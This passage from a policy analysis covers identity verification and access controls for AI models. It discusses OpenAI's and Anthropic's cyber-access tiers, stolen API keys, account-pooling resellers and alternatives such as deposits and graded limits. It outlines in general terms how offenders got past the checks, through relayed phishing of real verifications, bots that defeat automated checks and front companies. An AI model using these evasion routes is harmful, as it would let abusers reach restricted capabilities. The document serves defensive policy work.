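Two members of Congress have proposed a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors are also concerned with export controls, but companies could report a customer regardless of how much computing the customer uses.

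### What OpenAI and Anthropic already require

Model companies have gone further than the law requires. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the check to help OpenAI block developers from hostile countries and tie each developer to a single organisation.

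OpenAI's current rules are stricter. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation. They need an original document with a photograph and may have to take a selfie. Businesses may have to supply a registration or tax number and official records. OpenAI asks for verification only for certain products and models, and customers who fail it can keep the access they already have.

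The limit of one account per person matters most to sellers who pool accounts. By the earlier estimate, Poison Claude would have needed 1,744 new accounts a month. If each identity could be used to open an account once every 90 days, the service could have kept going indefinitely with the documents of about 5,200 people. If each could be used only once, it would have needed nearly 21,000 people's documents a year.

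Both companies also use identity checks to decide who can do risky security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) explains why with the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them. The wording doesn't show which, so OpenAI checks who is making the request.

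OpenAI widened the scheme in May 2026 and now calls it Daybreak, with a lower tier named Blue and a higher tier named Red. Approved customers get fewer refusals, though some safeguards remain. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in. Existing individual members have until 1 October 2026 to comply. Organisations that want to use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model through the API must also connect from an approved internet address, which makes a stolen API key much less useful.

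Anthropic's cyber verification program was running by April 2026, when the company approved Sunglasses as a participant, according to Sunglasses' *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*. In October, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
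| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | None for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Authorised test attacks on power grids and similar systems | 25 |

Individuals show a physical identity document and may have to take a selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with security certificates, and show a recent contract, test report or client reference. An offender could register a front company in an afternoon, but would have to plan ahead to give it a year of history and a plausible client.

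Anthropic also restricts resale. Members can apply to use the model on a customer's behalf, but they cannot yet offer a product that lets customers send it their own requests. This should keep unapproved users from reaching the model through an approved firm, if Anthropic notices when a firm breaks the terms.

Some of the most useful requirements concern API keys rather than customers' identities. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 that tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. With a seven-day limit, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates could have used a stolen key for a week at most, instead of about three weeks, before having to steal another.

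These schemes cover only a small part of the abuse described so far. They govern exceptions to the safeguards, so an offender who can work within the safeguards, or finds a way around them, never has to apply. The Aur0ra group did much of its work with a commercial coding assistant. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks ordinary users for identity documents, but does not say how it chooses those users.

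The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It has not said whether anyone unsuitable gained access. OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect the extra identification to prevent all misuse and also relies on its other safeguards.

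### Real documents in the wrong hands

According to Anthropic, GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked AI companies, sent victims to imitations of identity verification websites. Each imitation relayed the real check, so the victim completed a genuine verification while the actor captured the documents and the verified session. The actor then used that session to enter the service.

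The documents were real and their owner was present, so a better test for forgeries would not have helped. The actor's account-opening bots also got through automated identity checks. Anthropic gives no success rate or cost for either method and does not name AI companies among the bots' targets. The case shows that a determined criminal can defeat such checks, but not how much it costs to do so.

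Hardware keys solve part of this problem. A victim cannot give one away on a phishing site, so a thief has trouble getting into an account that already has a key. But a thief who opens a new account with stolen documents can register their own key.

The cost of a verified identity matters more to offenders who expect to earn less. A reseller who sells a $100 trial credit for $10 and pays $1.24 for a phone code would lose money if a verified identity cost more than $8.76. An extortionist such as GTG-2002, who could hope for thousands of dollars per organisation attacked, could afford hundreds for each identity. Identity checks are therefore more likely to drive out cheap pooled accounts than to stop serious extortion.

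Stolen identities also make account records inaccurate. If police ask who opened an account, the company will give them the name of one of the criminal's victims.

Banks have a similar problem with money mules, but knowing a mule's identity lets a bank take back the stolen money. An AI company cannot take back a victim's database once an agent has copied it, so the name on the account is useful only if it leads the police to the offender.

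Business checks are also weak because a registration number shows that a company exists, but not necessarily who owns it. Puplett (2026) reports in *The US KYC landscape just shifted. Here’s what banks need to understand* that the American government has permanently stopped requiring domestic companies to report their owners, and will delete the data it had collected. Banks now have to rely on what they find out from their own customers. An AI company that wanted to know who owned an American customer would have to do the same.

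Governments are extending identity checks to newer kinds of payment. In June 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, and four other regulators proposed requiring issuers of stablecoins (digital coins designed to hold a steady value) to run customer identification programmes (FinCEN, 2026). This could make some payments to resellers easier to trace. But coins can change hands many times after an issuer sells them, so the buyer on record may have no connection to the person who spends them on stolen model access.

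### The dispute over wider checks

Supporters of KYC want offenders to expect that they can be found. One stated purpose of the records in the 2024 draft was to help the police identify the people behind foreign accounts. Even a false identity can be useful evidence if an offender uses it more than once or pays for it from a traceable account.

Victims could benefit too, because they cannot sue or seek compensation from someone they cannot name. Under the draft, however, they would have depended on the police or a court to get the records, because cloud companies could not share them with third parties unless the law allowed it.

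Some supporters see identification as only a first step. In IT Brew (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan points out that OpenAI's check verifies an organisation but not each of its users, and argues that providers also need to study how users behave. The cases of stolen keys support this view, since only behaviour distinguished the thief from the owner.

Critics of identity checks worry about what else the information might be used for. The White House recently backed away from a plan to make banks collect customers' citizenship information. Anisha Steephen, a former Treasury adviser, calls such a requirement "immigration enforcement outsourced to private financial institutions" in American Banker's *Experts celebrate White House reversal on bank citizenship EO*. AI companies hold unusually private material, because people ask chatbots about their health, work and relationships. An identity check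 would link those conversations to a passport, and a thief or a government could obtain both together.

Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes completing the verification process and then being rejected without a chance to retry. Another user suggests the programmer's region might be the problem. OpenAI may block accounts used outside the countries it supports, and it does not offer Daybreak everywhere.

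The number of honest people affected depends on how widely a company applies the check. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 2 per cent of honest customers and stops half of all offenders. Among a million customers, including 1,000 offenders, it would stop 500 offenders and reject 19,980 honest people, or about 40 for each offender stopped. If the company applied it only to the 10,000 accounts in the earlier example that asked for help with exploits, of which 500 belonged to attackers, it would stop 250 attackers and reject 190 honest professionals, fewer than one for each attacker stopped.

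These error rates are invented, since neither company publishes its own. But the comparison supports limiting the strictest checks to risky work, as both companies have done.

Excluded customers may also turn to illicit resellers, as researchers in countries without official access already have. A universal identity check would give more people a reason to use these resellers, including some who could pass but prefer not to hand over a passport. Their legitimate traffic would make criminals on the same services harder to detect.

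Compliance costs are another objection. The 2024 draft required written procedures, ongoing checks, yearly certificates and supervision of foreign resellers. Small cloud companies cannot spread these costs over millions of customers as large ones can. Kharon reports that in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on similar grounds that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

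Finally, offenders can buy elsewhere. An American law would apply to American companies and perhaps their foreign resellers, but companies in other countries can host open models such as DeepSeek's. Like bans, identity checks would have the most effect where American models remain clearly better than the alternatives.

### Deposits, limits and labels

A provider can also make accounts more expensive without learning anyone's name. The simplest way is to ask for a payment card, but that did not stop PurpleUrchin's cryptominers, who left bills unpaid. Requiring payment to clear before the customer can use the service would have worked better against them.

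A refundable deposit goes further. If a provider held $200 and kept it when it banned an account for abuse, each ban would cost an offender as much as the $200 account in the earlier example, where a ban after every ten targets raised the break-even value to $2,040. An honest customer would get the deposit back and lose only the interest, about $10 a year at 5 per cent.

Many students and programmers in poorer countries could not spare $200 for a deposit. A provider that earned money from bans would need an independent appeals process. If an offender paid the deposit with a stolen card, the card's owner could reclaim the money, and the provider would bear the penalty.

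Graded limits burden honest customers less. A provider could give new accounts a small allowance and raise it as they built up a record of normal use and paid bills. Like a smaller trial credit, a low starting limit makes pooled accounts less profitable, and it also slows heavy users. At $3 per million tokens, the planning agents' work in the ARTEX intrusion described earlier would cost $4,200. If new accounts could use only $100 worth in their first month, the attacker would need 42 of them. At ten cents per million, the same work would cost $140 and take two accounts, so graded limits do more to protect expensive models than cheap ones.

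Providers could let customers choose among these options. Someone who needed a high limit immediately could show an identity document or pay a deposit, and someone who wanted to stay anonymous could wait. An offender could wait too, but would have to pay for weeks of ordinary-looking use on each account, and would lose that time and money with every ban.

None of this stops a thief who uses an established customer's key, because the customer has already earned a high limit. Spending caps, short-lived keys and lists of approved internet addresses work better against theft and require no new information about the customer.

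Agent identifiers would put the check at the point where an agent connects to other systems. Each agent would carry a label identifying the provider or account responsible for it, without naming the person. A website could then report a misbehaving agent to its provider, which could trace the account and close it.

Attackers would leave the label off, and their tools usually run on machines they control, so the model provider cannot label the traffic itself. Labels would be more useful for recognising legitimate agents. A company could let labelled agents into its public services and treat unlabelled automated traffic with more suspicion, although an attacker with a stolen login could still pass for an employee.
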